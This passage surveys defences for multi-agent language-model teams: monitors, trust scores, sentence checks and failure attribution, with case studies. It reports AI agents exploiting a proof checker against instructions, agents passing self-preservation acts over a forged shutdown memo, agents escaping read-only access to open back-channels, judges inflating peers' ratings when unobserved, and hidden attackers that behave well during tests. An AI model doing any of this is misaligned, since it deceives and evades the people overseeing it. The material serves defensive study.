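With one restart, the share of games won rose by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-70B and 10.3 for Qwen-2.5-72B. The gains were smaller, 4.1 to 7.0 points, in a version where every agent had the same role. Barbi and colleagues report a gain of at most 2.5% on code generation. In a fishing game where agents have to avoid exhausting a shared stock, the stock lasted to the end in 11 of 20 games (55%) instead of 7 (35%) for Qwen-1.5-110B, a difference that could easily be chance.

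The timing of a restart matters, although even restarts at random moments would be expected to help somewhat, since they give the team a second attempt. The best trained monitor raised Qwen's success rate from 59.8% to 70.1%, while the worst raised it only to 62.0%, even though games took about the same number of turns with either. Redoing only the suspect agent's turn, without clearing the channel, gave 56.6%, no better than doing nothing, probably because the agent could still read the false statements.

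Barbi and colleagues examined 50 alarms and found a recognizable fault in 76% of them. In 48% of the alarms, an agent had shared false information, and in another 28% it had repeated a question, lost track of its role or forgotten something it had been told. They found no fault in the other 24%, though with only 50 alarms the true share could be from about 14% to 37%. That rate would be high if each alarm led to exclusion, but here a false alarm only means the team takes some extra turns.

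The monitor measures hesitation rather than error, so it may miss an agent that is confidently wrong or has already decided to mislead. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which an outside company running one of the agents may not provide.

### Scoring an agent by its effect on the others

In *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) evaluate each message by its effect on the discussion. A separate language model compares every message with the receiver's next reply and gives the pair a score *g*: 1 if the message contributed to the reply, 0 if it made little difference and −1 if the reply contradicts the message.

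The scoring then runs backwards from the last round, where an agent scores 1 if it agrees with the team's final answer and −1 if it does not. In each earlier round, agent *i* scores

Score(i) = (1/k) Σ g_ij × Score(j)

where k is the number of agents that received its message and Score(j) is receiver *j*'s score in the next round. The method averages each agent's scores over all rounds. If an agent's average differs from the others' by a mean of 1.5 or more, the method cuts off its messages.

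Suppose five agents discuss a question for two rounds and agent E disagrees with the other four throughout. In the last round, the four score 1 and E scores −1. All four contradicted E's first message, so E also scores −1 for the first round. Each of the others scores 1 for that round, because three agents with positive scores agreed with it and E, whose score is negative, contradicted it. E's score is 2 points away from everyone else's, and the method removes E.

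This calculation gives the same numbers whether or not E is right, so if the other four agents share a mistake, the team loses its only correct agent.

An attacker that persuades the others should also stand out, because they end up supporting its answer instead of one another's. But the rule can miss an attacker that succeeds quickly. If E persuades all four agents between the first and second rounds, it averages 1 and they average 0, a gap below the threshold. If E persuades them just before the last round of a four-round discussion, the gap reaches 1.5 and the rule catches E.

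Wu and colleagues tested the method on exam questions with GPT-4o, after manipulating one agent to argue for wrong answers. It detected the attacker 91% of the time in a team of five equals and 93% of the time in a team of five answerers and two reviewers. G-Safeguard, a trained classifier, detected the attacker 87% and 89% of the time. The attack lowered the first team's accuracy from 89% to 76%, and the defence raised it to 86%.

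When detection failed, the method tended to flag the agents the attacker had influenced most. Cutting off these victims still limits the damage, but may leave the attacker in the team. The threshold of 1.5 was the value that worked best in these experiments, so the method may perform somewhat worse on new tasks.

A detection rate also does not measure how often the method removes an agent from a team with no attacker. If attacks are rare, these false alarms could easily outnumber correct detections.

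### How one stubborn agent moves a team

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain an attacker's influence with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people in a group change their opinions. Each agent has a belief *b*, the probability it gives to an answer, and updates it every round:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ w_ij b_j(t)

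Here s_i is the agent's initial belief and γ_i is its stubbornness, the weight it always gives to that belief. A share α_i of the remaining weight goes to its current belief, and the rest goes to its peers' beliefs. The trust weights w_ij divide the peers' share among them and add to 1. If γ_i is zero for every agent, this is the same repeated averaging as in the networked controllers, where one agent that never changes its value pulls all the others to that value.

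Take three agents that all hear one another. Agents A and B are sound and initially give the right answer a probability of 0.9. Agent C gives it 0 and never changes. Let γ be 0.2 and α be 0.5 for the sound agents, which trust their two peers equally. After one round, each sound agent's belief in the right answer is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.72

It drops below 0.5 in the fifth round and settles at 0.45. Without offering any evidence, one agent has made two others doubt an answer they were almost sure of. The table shows how the result changes if the team alters one thing at a time.

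| Change | Sound agents' final belief in the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Trust in C falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Sound agents' stubbornness rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Three more sound agents join | 0.64 |
| Sound agents have no stubbornness | 0 |

More stubbornness protects the sound agents but also makes them harder to correct. If an agent starts at 0.2 and its peers stay at 0.9, it ends at 0.67 with a stubbornness of 0.2 but only reaches 0.50 with a stubbornness of 0.4. Because of this drawback, and because extra agents cost money to run, Abedini and colleagues concentrate on trust, which can reduce a misreporting agent's influence without making the others less willing to learn from each other.

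The agents in Abedini and colleagues' experiments discuss questions in ordinary language, without using the equation, and state their beliefs as numbers after each round. The researchers fit the equation to those numbers afterwards. For six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the fitted equation explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in beliefs. When fitted only on the rounds up to the seventh, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. This is a good fit, though late rounds are fairly easy to predict because beliefs have often stopped changing by then.

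The attacker misled the other agents most often when it was at the center of the network. In teams of six, Abedini and colleagues measured how often sound agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. The rate was 24% when the attacker could talk only to a central agent, 33% when everyone could talk to everyone, and 65% when the attacker was the central agent. Many teams use a central agent to hand out work and collect the results, so that agent needs more protection than the rest.

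### Setting trust from questions with known answers

The system's owner first estimates trust by giving each agent ten warm-up questions with known answers. An agent's trust is the square of its accuracy, so one that gets 80% right has a trust of 0.64. A program then prints each sender's trust next to its messages and tells the readers to give more weight to trusted senders. The agents cannot change these numbers.

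This down-weighting worked well against an attacker that answered wrongly from the start. With Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate fell from 22% to 3%. A slower version starts every agent's trust at 0.5 and updates it on a random fifth of the real questions. It helped four of the five models tested, but with MiniMax-M2.5 the attack success rate rose from 10% to 16%.

The method has an important advantage over the node scores because it compares agents with the truth instead of with the team. An agent that is right when the others are wrong therefore gains trust. But ten questions are a small sample. A sound agent that is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer correct, and its trust would then be 0.36 or less for the rest of the run.

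The owner also needs questions that resemble the real work and have known answers. These are easy to find when the work is answering exam questions, but much harder to find when the team is investigating something nobody knows yet.

### Correcting a message and keeping its sender

All of these methods judge an agent or a whole discussion. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, check each sentence separately, which suits messages that mix true and false claims. After every round, their method, called STAR, does the following:

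1. A language model acting as verifier marks each sentence of a message as true or false and states its confidence.
2. For each false sentence, it explains the error and writes a correct statement.
3. It adds up its confidence over the false sentences to get the sender's suspicion score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the other agents receive the corrected message, and the sender loses its vote on the final answer.

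For example, a message with two false sentences, marked with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, scores 1.5. In the pump message, the method would correct the March price but leave the current price unchanged, so the team could still use what the sender got right.

Luo and colleagues tested STAR on three sets of multiple-choice questions with Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some attackers worked separately, while others read one another's arguments and adapted their own. The teams' average success rate was about 36% when the attackers worked separately and 30% when they coordinated. Averaged over both kinds of attack, STAR raised the success rate by 37 percentage points.

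The table gives success rates against coordinated attackers on two of the three question sets, MMLU (general academic subjects) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

| Questions and model | No defence | G-Safeguard | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen-Plus | 72% | 85% | 86% |
| MMLU, GPT-5-Nano | 39% | 70% | 80% |
| MMLU, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30% | 59% | 77% |
| LogiQA, Qwen-Plus | 43% | 73% | 74% |
| LogiQA, GPT-5-Nano | 7% | 52% | 41% |
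| LogiQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5% | 47% | 53% |

STAR did best on factual questions and did worse than G-Safeguard on one of the logic tests, possibly because an argument can be wrong even if each sentence in it looks reasonable. For the same reason, STAR would not flag the agent that reported only its three successful tests.

The verifier can also check reports only against what it knows or can work out. If an agent reports that a file was empty, the verifier has to open the file or trust the agent.

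Because the suspicion score is a sum, long messages are more likely to exceed the threshold. If the verifier wrongly marks 3% of true sentences, a message of 20 true sentences has a 46% chance of at least one false mark, compared with 14% for a message of five. Dividing the score by the number of sentences would remove this bias, but an attacker could then hide one important lie among many true sentences.

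Wrongly flagging an agent does less harm here than wrongly excluding it, since the agent can still contribute. But the agent loses its vote, and the verifier may replace a true statement with a false one that now appears to have been checked.

### Finding where an error began

An agent that states an error may have got it from another agent. Suppose a search agent misreads a pump's price, a second agent includes that price in a summary, and a third reads the summary and places the order. The third agent's message is the first to cause harm, but replacing that agent would not help, because a new agent would read the same summary.

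In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to trace each failure to its decisive error, which they define as the earliest step at which correcting one action would have turned the failure into a success. A language model acting as judge reads the log of a failed task and selects an agent and a step. Three evaluators with different instructions then review the selection and vote on it, and the researchers use the results to train the judge further.

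The best version, which used the small model Qwen2.5-7B, named the right agent in 69% of failures and the right step in 38%. With GPT-4o as judge, the figures were 62% and 31%. Earlier methods reached at most 45% and 19% with the same small model. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 42, which suggests a small test set. If so, the best version's true accuracy at naming the right agent could be anywhere between about 54% and 81%.

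At this level of accuracy, a team that excluded the named agent after every failure would remove the wrong one about three times in ten. Undoing the work from the named step onwards is safer. Most predictions were within two steps of the true one, so restarting slightly earlier would usually remove the error.

One of the failures shows why blame is hard to assign. A user asked how much money someone could make by collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. A "recycling expert" agent repeatedly failed to find a price, and a "validation expert" then assumed one. The validation expert later noted that the team should check Wikipedia again, but the task ended with an answer based on the assumed price. The benchmark lists the validation expert as the agent at fault. But if the price could be found, the recycling expert could have prevented the failure earlier, so under the definition that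 agent might be at fault instead.

The methods that Xia and colleagues tested often blamed the wrong agent when the team included one that verified results or browsed the web. Such agents often work late in a task, where earlier mistakes first become visible. They are also among the most common true sources of failure, so a method that has learned to blame them will often be right, which makes its bias hard to notice. A network that excluded agents on this evidence could gradually remove the ones that check its results.

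Finding the misleading agent would be easier if every claim in the channel linked to the message or document it came from. A program could then trace the pump's price back to the search result, but it would still have to determine whether the search agent misread the page or the page was wrong.

### An attacker that behaves well during the test

The failures in that study were honest mistakes. An agent that hides its intent is harder to find, because it can give good answers whenever it expects someone to check. Abedini and colleagues tested this with an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and then began to mislead the team. The table shows how often the attacker got a sound agent to change a right answer to a wrong one. In the first two columns of results, the attacker gave wrong answers from the start.

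| Model | Open attacker, no defence | Open attacker, warm-up trust | Hidden attacker, warm-up trust | Hidden attacker, warm-up trust with later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

For every model, warm-up trust made the hidden attacker far more successful than an open attacker facing no defence. The hidden attacker had earned a high score, and the program told the other agents to rely on it. With GPT-OSS-120B, the attack succeeded almost every time against a team that was quite resistant by itself.

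Later checks on a random fifth of the questions repaired much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case because the attacker knew which questions were part of the warm-up. But the test was easier for the defence in another way, because the attacker misled the team on every question after the warm-up. An attacker that lied on only one question in 50 would have a false answer checked about once in 250 questions, and its accuracy would otherwise look excellent.

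The other methods have different weaknesses against hidden intent. Sentence checks do not depend on the sender's past behaviour, so a good reputation doesn't help an attacker, but a report that leaves out important facts can still pass. Node scores can expose an agent that others contradict, but an attacker can avoid this by agreeing with the majority until an important decision. Yang and colleagues describe two compromised agents that coordinate through messages that look harmless to everyone else. Each message passes inspection, and the team mistakes the two agents' agreement for independent support.

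### What a stated confidence is worth

A language model can indicate how likely it is to be wrong by stating a confidence, such as "I am 90% sure". This is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If it is poorly calibrated, the stated confidence doesn't show its actual error rate.

STAR adds up the verifier's stated confidence, so it depends on that confidence being well calibrated. Luo and colleagues justify relying on it by citing studies from 2022 and 2023 that found models could give well-calibrated estimates. Those studies are older than GPT-5-Nano, one of the models in their tests, and good calibration in one model does not guarantee it in another. STAR's success is only indirect evidence of good calibration, since the method might work nearly as well if it just counted false sentences.

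Xia and colleagues' evaluators also state their confidence, and their votes are weighted by it. If one evaluator blames the search agent with a confidence of 0.95 and two blame the summarizer with 0.45 each, the search agent gets the blame by 0.95 to 0.90. One overconfident evaluator can therefore outvote two cautious ones. A satellite operator gains the same advantage by understating its error.

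To check an agent's calibration against known answers, a team needs many questions. Suppose an agent claims to be 90% sure but is right 80% of the time. In ten questions it will typically get eight right. An agent that was right 90% of the time would get eight or fewer about 26% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of overconfidence. With 100 questions, a score of 80 would be strong evidence.

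The team could also encourage agents to state their confidence honestly by giving each answer a penalty equal to the squared difference between the agent's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). An agent that is right 80% of the time has an average penalty of 0.16 if it always states 80%, and 0.20 if it always states 100%.

Barbi and colleagues use token probabilities instead of the confidence that agents state. Their monitor learns from past games how these probabilities relate to success, so the probabilities only have to differ between games the team goes on to win and games it loses, and need not be calibrated.

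### When several models make the same mistake

Even perfectly calibrated agents can mislead a team if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

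Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. Accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a team's agents with better models will therefore reduce mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect by comparing answers.

More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, so the correct answer was nearly always somewhere in the group, but the vote often rejected it. (A team without an answer key would not know which model was best, so it could not simply have used that one.)

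Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

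An example with five agents shows how this affects peer agreement. Each agent answers questions with four options and is right 80% of the time. In the independent case, the agents' errors are unrelated and fall evenly on the three wrong options. In the shared case, agents A to D run on the same model and all choose the same wrong answer on 10% of questions. On the other questions, each is independently right 88.9% of the time, which keeps its overall accuracy at 80%. Agent E runs on a different model, and its errors are unrelated to theirs.

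Suppose A, B, C and D agree on one answer and E gives another. If all errors are independent, there are two main explanations:

- The four are right and E is wrong: 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082
- E is right and the four made the same mistake: 0.8 × 0.2⁴ × (1/3)³ = 0.00005

The odds against E are more than 1,700 to 1, and the team can safely ignore it. With shared errors, the same two explanations have very different probabilities:

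- The four are right and E is wrong: 0.9 × 0.889⁴ × 0.2 = 0.112
- E is right and the four fell into the trap: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.080

The table also allows for the small chance that all five are wrong.

| | Independent errors | Errors shared by A to D |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of the five agents are right | 94% | 88% |
| E disagrees with the other four, who all agree | 8.2% of questions | 20.6% of questions |
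| E is right when this happens | 0.06% of the time | 39% of the time |
| A disagrees with the other four, who all agree | 8.2% of questions | 5.6% of questions |

In the shared case, all five agents are equally accurate, but E stands alone almost four times as often as A. A rule that excludes agents for repeated disagreement would therefore remove E first. The team would lose the only agent that could warn it about the trap, and the remaining four would agree more often, which might look like an improvement.

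If E were a better model, right 95% of the time, it would be right in 75% of the cases where it disagreed with all four of the others. Its node score, as Wu and colleagues compute it, would still be the lowest each time.

An outside judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. A verifier that makes the same mistake as A to D would mark E's correct sentence as false and replace it with an incorrect one.

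A team can reduce the risk by giving agents that share a model or a source a single vote. A to D then have one vote between them, and E has another. The team cannot break this tie without outside evidence, but the tie at least prompts it to look for some. It could open the original document, run the code or ask a person. If the agents are writing mathematical proofs, as in the next section, a program can check the logic of each step, so the team does not need a vote to know whether a proof is valid.

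## A shared library of proofs: agents that found false entries but could not remove them

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, false proofs made up nearly half of a library shared by AI agents after an hour and a half. About a quarter of the agents found out and objected, but none of them could remove an entry. A program can check proofs, so a shared library of them should be easier to keep sound than a feed of prices or positions. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues, describes the episode. The technology site tbreak dates the paper to 3 September 2026.

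### How the library worked

The experiment gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 conjectures to prove. The conjectures were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof's logic. They ranged from simple problems to unsolved ones, according to *Import AI 472*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research.

The agents could post on a public message board and send one another direct messages. Whenever the checker accepted a proof, the system automatically stored the file in the library, where every agent could study it. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the problem then closed for good, and only the first agent to solve it got the credit.

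Each entry in the library is therefore a report that a certain file proves a certain conjecture. A false entry does harm because agents may borrow its methods and because they lose the chance to solve the problem properly.

Each agent's instructions forbade cheating and warned that a cheat would earn no credit. Only the checker enforced these instructions, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

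### How the false proofs spread

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had properly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found a flaw in the checker that let false proofs through. Within 27 minutes, the checker had accepted false proofs of all 34 remaining problems.

The library helped to spread the method. Agents that read recent entries to learn good technique came across false ones, worked out how they had passed and kept notes for their own use. Some readers therefore learned from false entries how to produce more of them, a problem in addition to the misleading effect that a false entry shares with an aircraft's false position. Agents also passed the method on in direct messages.

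Clark gives the size of four groups. As there were 100 agents, the percentages are also the numbers of agents.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it, and warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on the problems without noticing |

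The converts had seen false proofs enter the library without penalty, so the warning in their instructions began to look like a bluff. They also kept losing problems to agents that had done far less work. The groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. Two agents that cheated, prover-zeta and prover-iota, also reported the flaw and proposed repairs, so a rule that removed every cheat would have removed them too.

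The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it is unlikely to have been a fluke. The size of each group could still vary a lot between runs.

A simple check on the rate of progress might have revealed the problem without anyone reading a proof. At the pace of the first 57 minutes, the agents would have solved about 18 more problems in the next 27 minutes. They appeared to solve 34, even though the remaining problems were probably harder. A monitor could have paused the library when its growth sped up, and a person could then have read the latest entries.

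### What the whistleblowers checked and whom they told

The agent prover-beta lost a difficult problem to another agent, opened the winning entry to see how it worked, and found no real mathematics in it. It told three other agents about this by direct message, filed formal bug reports demanding disqualifications, and stopped proving until someone restored the library's integrity.

Prover-rho went further and tested the checker. It built its own file and confirmed that the checker would accept a false proof, but did not submit one. It then warned everyone on the public board, filed a bug report and left the simulation. Its test result is better evidence than an agent's opinion of someone else's file, because anyone who doubts it can repeat the test.

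Another agent, prover-phi, asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. It also guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test the agents' honesty. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better, so the share of whistleblowers could be lower in ordinary work.

Several agents also suggested a stronger checker that would run in a separate environment and confirm that the theorem a file proves is the one the organisers set.

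None of this changed the library. The bug reports went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the researchers did so after the run, and the agents could not dispute an entry, delete it or penalize its author. Without a filter, the FAA's monitor could not exclude bad data either.

The warnings also reached few agents in time. Prover-beta messaged three of the other 99 agents. Prover-rho posted publicly, but wrote that "all problems have been solved", which suggests there was little left to protect by then. Naming the method in a public warning also risks showing potential cheats what to try. A monitored private channel would avoid this, provided someone acted on the reports quickly.

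### Whether a majority vote would have worked

Suppose the agents could have voted to remove a false entry, with the 24 whistleblowers in favour and the 14 cheats against. If removal needed the votes of more than half of all 100 agents, it would have failed with only 24. If it needed more than half of the votes cast, and the unaware agents abstained, it would have passed with 63%, though that would not have been enough under a two-thirds rule. If the unaware agents had voted to trust the checker, which they had good reason to do, the entry would have survived by 76 votes to 24.

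Even the favourable result assumes that all 24 whistleblowers knew about the same entry. If each had examined just one of the 34 false entries, chosen at random, about 49% of those entries, or (33/34)²⁴, would on average have gone unexamined. The count of 24 also covers the whole run, so fewer agents would have been ready to vote while the false proofs were still arriving.

Most agents in such a vote have not examined the entry. The system could instead pick five agents at random to examine each new entry before that entry closes the problem. The 14 cheats among the 100 agents would hold a majority on only about 2% of these panels. Each agent would need to examine three or four entries for the panels to cover all 71. Relying on these panels assumes that every other agent recognizes a false proof, which is optimistic because they all run on the same model and may overlook the same faults.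 But the whistleblowers recognized the false proofs while running on that model too.

This case does not even require a panel. One agent can show that a proof is false with a test that others can repeat, however many agents believe the proof. The library could therefore suspend an entry when one agent supplies such a test, and let a stricter checker or a person decide. A wrong challenge would lead only to a second check and a short delay.

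### The argument for sanctions and shared rules

Paglieri and colleagues argue that the episode shows more than the need for a better checker. According to The Next Web, they expect agents to respond to each repair by looking for new flaws, with the advantage of speed and persistence. They propose institutions instead, drawing on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems.

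On this view, the library is a commons, a resource that everyone uses and anyone can spoil. One remedy is graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher if the offence continues. The first step might be to withdraw the false entry and reopen the problem. After a second offence, the author's proofs might need review before entry, and after a third the author might lose the right to submit.

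A scale like this limits the harm of a mistaken judgement, because the penalty for a first offence is light. It would also give agents evidence that the rules are real, which the converts lacked. But it may be too slow. The 14 cheats submitted 34 false proofs, an average of 2.4 each, so many of them might never have reached a third offence. They could have submitted two each, 28 in total, before any of them did. In these 27 minutes, nearly all the benefit would have come from the first step, which acts on the entry and hardly affects its author.

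The other remedy is what Ostrom called collective-choice rules, which let the people who use a resource help make its rules. Agents that work with the library every minute may notice a bad rule before its designers do. For example, some agents saw that permanently closing a problem after one accepted proof rewarded agents that cheated, and asked for the problems to be reopened.

The paper also argues, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express, that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". Clark describes a recent example in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to have read-only access to the internet found a way to write about 18,000 posts on a German wiki and used them to share answers. The library and the direct messages spread the cheating, but they also let agents discover it and warn one another. Without them the method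 would probably have spread more slowly, but prover-theta could have kept submitting false proofs without anyone being able to notice.

### The case for a sound checker

A sound checker would have rejected prover-theta's first false proof at about 12:15, so the other agents would have had no false entry to copy and nothing to vote on or punish. Kumari reports that the researchers called their checker lightweight and did not regard it as a full test of whether a proof establishes the intended statement. The experiment therefore shows how agents behave when a checker is weak, but gives little evidence of how long a strong one would keep working.

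The cat-and-mouse argument is persuasive when a checker looks for known tricks, because agents can keep inventing new ones. It is weaker when a checker accepts only proofs it has verified. Mathematics is one of the few subjects where such a checker is possible, and the whistleblowers proposed one. It could also clean the library afterwards. Running it again on 71 files would find the false proofs, and any later proofs that relied on them, without anyone having to decide which agents to trust.

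Even a perfect proof checker can confirm only that a file proves the formal statement, not that the statement correctly expresses the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. It also covers only the library, not the message board, where an agent could claim to have almost finished a problem so that its rivals would give up.

A sound checker should come first where one is possible, because it protects honest agents without needing their time or judgement. Sanctions matter more for claims that no program can check, such as a language-model agent's account of what a supplier said or a robot's report of what it saw.

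The designers could also remove much of the temptation by changing the rule that closes a problem. If an accepted proof stayed provisional for an hour while others could challenge it, a false proof would no longer immediately close the problem to honest agents. Agents could build on a new proof at once, at their own risk, or wait.

### What agents might do with a power to exclude

Giving agents the power to remove entries or exclude their authors would have helped the whistleblowers, but the 14 cheats would have had it too. In a race to be first, a cheat could challenge a rival's valid proof to reopen the problem and then claim the credit. If any ten agents could suspend another, the cheats would have had enough votes to suspend every whistleblower. Drivers could abuse misbehaviour reports in the same way to get an honest car's certificates revoked.

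Some agents have already held such a power in simulations. Euronews (2026) reported that Emergence AI, a New York company that develops AI agents, ran five simulated worlds in which agents could die if they ran out of energy or if a council meeting voted against them. This shows that designers are willing to give agents the power, but not how well agents use it.

A later experiment by the same company gives some evidence about rules that agents make together. It began on 29 June 2026 with 80 agents split evenly among eight simulated towns, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Seven of the towns each used a single, different model for all their agents, and the eighth used a mix. Inc. Russia adds that the agents could amend their town's constitution if at least 70% of those still alive agreed.

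On the tenth day, the researchers showed the agents a forged memo from their town's administration. It claimed that humans were preparing a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including the town itself. Agents in every town began to act on the claim without first checking it. The memo had been out for 78 minutes when the agents in the town that ran on Gemini passed an act to preserve their legacy. Over the next five days they approved several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. It isn't clear that the memo caused all of these changes.

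A misreporting agent could exploit this haste to get another agent excluded, just by sending the group a convincing false accusation. A 70% majority offers little protection if everyone believes the same message. Inc. Russia also reports the researchers' warning that each town ran only once, so the results show that such behaviour can happen but not how often it does.

The power to exclude is safer if it applies to entries before it applies to agents. A library could let any agent suspend an entry by supplying a repeatable test, keep a public record of each challenge, and restore the entry if the challenge fails. An agent whose challenges kept failing would lose the right to make them. Decisions to exclude an agent could stay with a person or with an outside service that does not compete for the problems. Excluding agents this way would be slower, but the suspended entries would do no harm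 in the meantime.

### Planted material that outlasts its sender

Excluding a sender stops its new messages, but other agents may have stored the earlier ones. The experiment with 80 agents shows how long stored messages can matter. Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent the towns three waves of malicious messages. One town had already failed because all its agents had run out of energy. In each of the other seven, agents recognized the threat and warned the rest.

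Some agents still kept interacting with the material, and several times saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious link again. Techno-Science points out that someone checking immediately after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

Suppose an agent comes across a stored item at random, once every 46 hours on average. One case can't establish that average, but it gives a sense of scale. Watching the agent for an hour would reveal the item about 2% of the time, compared with 41% for a day and 97% for a week. A team should search its agents' memories for planted material, because waiting for an agent to use it may take days.

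Removing the apparent sender could even have made things worse. The first wave came from an unknown sender, but the second falsely appeared to come from a resident of the town. Removing that resident would have been a false exclusion and would have left the saved copies in place.

A stored claim can also survive in more than one form. *Emergence World* (2026), the company's description of its platform, describes three kinds of memory for each agent: an automatic record of events, diaries in which the agent summarizes them, and notes on how far it trusts each of the others. Deleting a planted message from the record would leave any summary of it in the diary, perhaps without the sender's name. It would also leave the trust the sender had gained, and an accomplice the sender had recommended could still benefit from that trust.

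The proof library had the same problem. Prover-theta saved its discovery for future runs, and other cheating agents wrote the method into their reference files. Prover-rho, a whistleblower, also recorded the flaw in its memory. Excluding prover-theta after a few minutes, or even deleting every false entry, would have left the method in all these notes.

Networked controllers can undo a false value's influence by subtracting it from their own values, but a false claim can't be subtracted from text. A team has to find every copy, which is much easier if each stored item lists the items it drew on. Suppose entry 52 uses a result from entry 40, and an agent's notes refer to entry 52. If entry 40 turns out to be false, a program can follow these links and mark entry 52 and the notes for review. It will miss any notes in which an agent restated the idea from entry 40 without linking to it.

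Marking a false item is often better than deleting it. If the library kept the entry with a note explaining why it is false, an agent that found another copy could look it up. Deletion would also remove the evidence needed to judge the author or correct a mistaken decision. For dangerous material, such as a working malicious link, the library could remove the content and keep only the warning.

A correction published in one place may not reach the other copies. In the town that ran on DeepSeek, some agents checked the forged memo and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. A feed that records who has read each item can send those readers the correction with a request to update their notes. Readmission of an excluded agent should also wait for these updates, because an agent with a repaired program could otherwise return and read its old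 false claim in another agent's diary.

### Judges that protect their peers

All these remedies need someone to judge entries or agents, and teams often give that job to another language model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (around the start of April 2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues asked models to evaluate the work of other models. A poor rating would lead to the other model's shutdown. All the models tested showed some tendency to protect the other model without being asked, for example by giving it a better rating than its work deserved.

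The tendency was stronger when the judge had a record of good cooperation with the model it was judging, but it appeared even when the record was bad. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that some judges graded accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the ratings when they thought nobody was. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to complete such tasks. An open refusal does less harm to a shared feed than an inflated rating, because the owner knows that a judgement is missing.

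*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, some rates differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI system with a human employee who faced dismissal, and the four models tested protected the employee about as much as the AI system. Loyalty to other AI systems is therefore a poor explanation. The judges may be reluctant to seriously harm whomever they are rating.

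Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports critics' argument that the original study's results may reflect how the researchers set up the experiment. The proof library also gives some reason for caution about those results. Gemini models were among those that protected their peers in the study, yet the library's whistleblowers, which also ran on a Gemini model, readily reported other agents and asked for their disqualification. These whistleblowers were competing with the agents they accused, and the penalty they requested was a loss of credit rather than a shutdown. Either difference from the study could explain their behaviour.

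If the severity of the penalty matters, graduated sanctions have another advantage, since a judge would have less reason to hide a first offence if the author loses only one entry for it. The team's owner can also hide the penalty from the judge. The judge would see a proof or a report without its author's name and decide only whether it is correct, and a separate program would apply the sanction. Leaving out the name also keeps the judge from favouring an agent it has worked well with.

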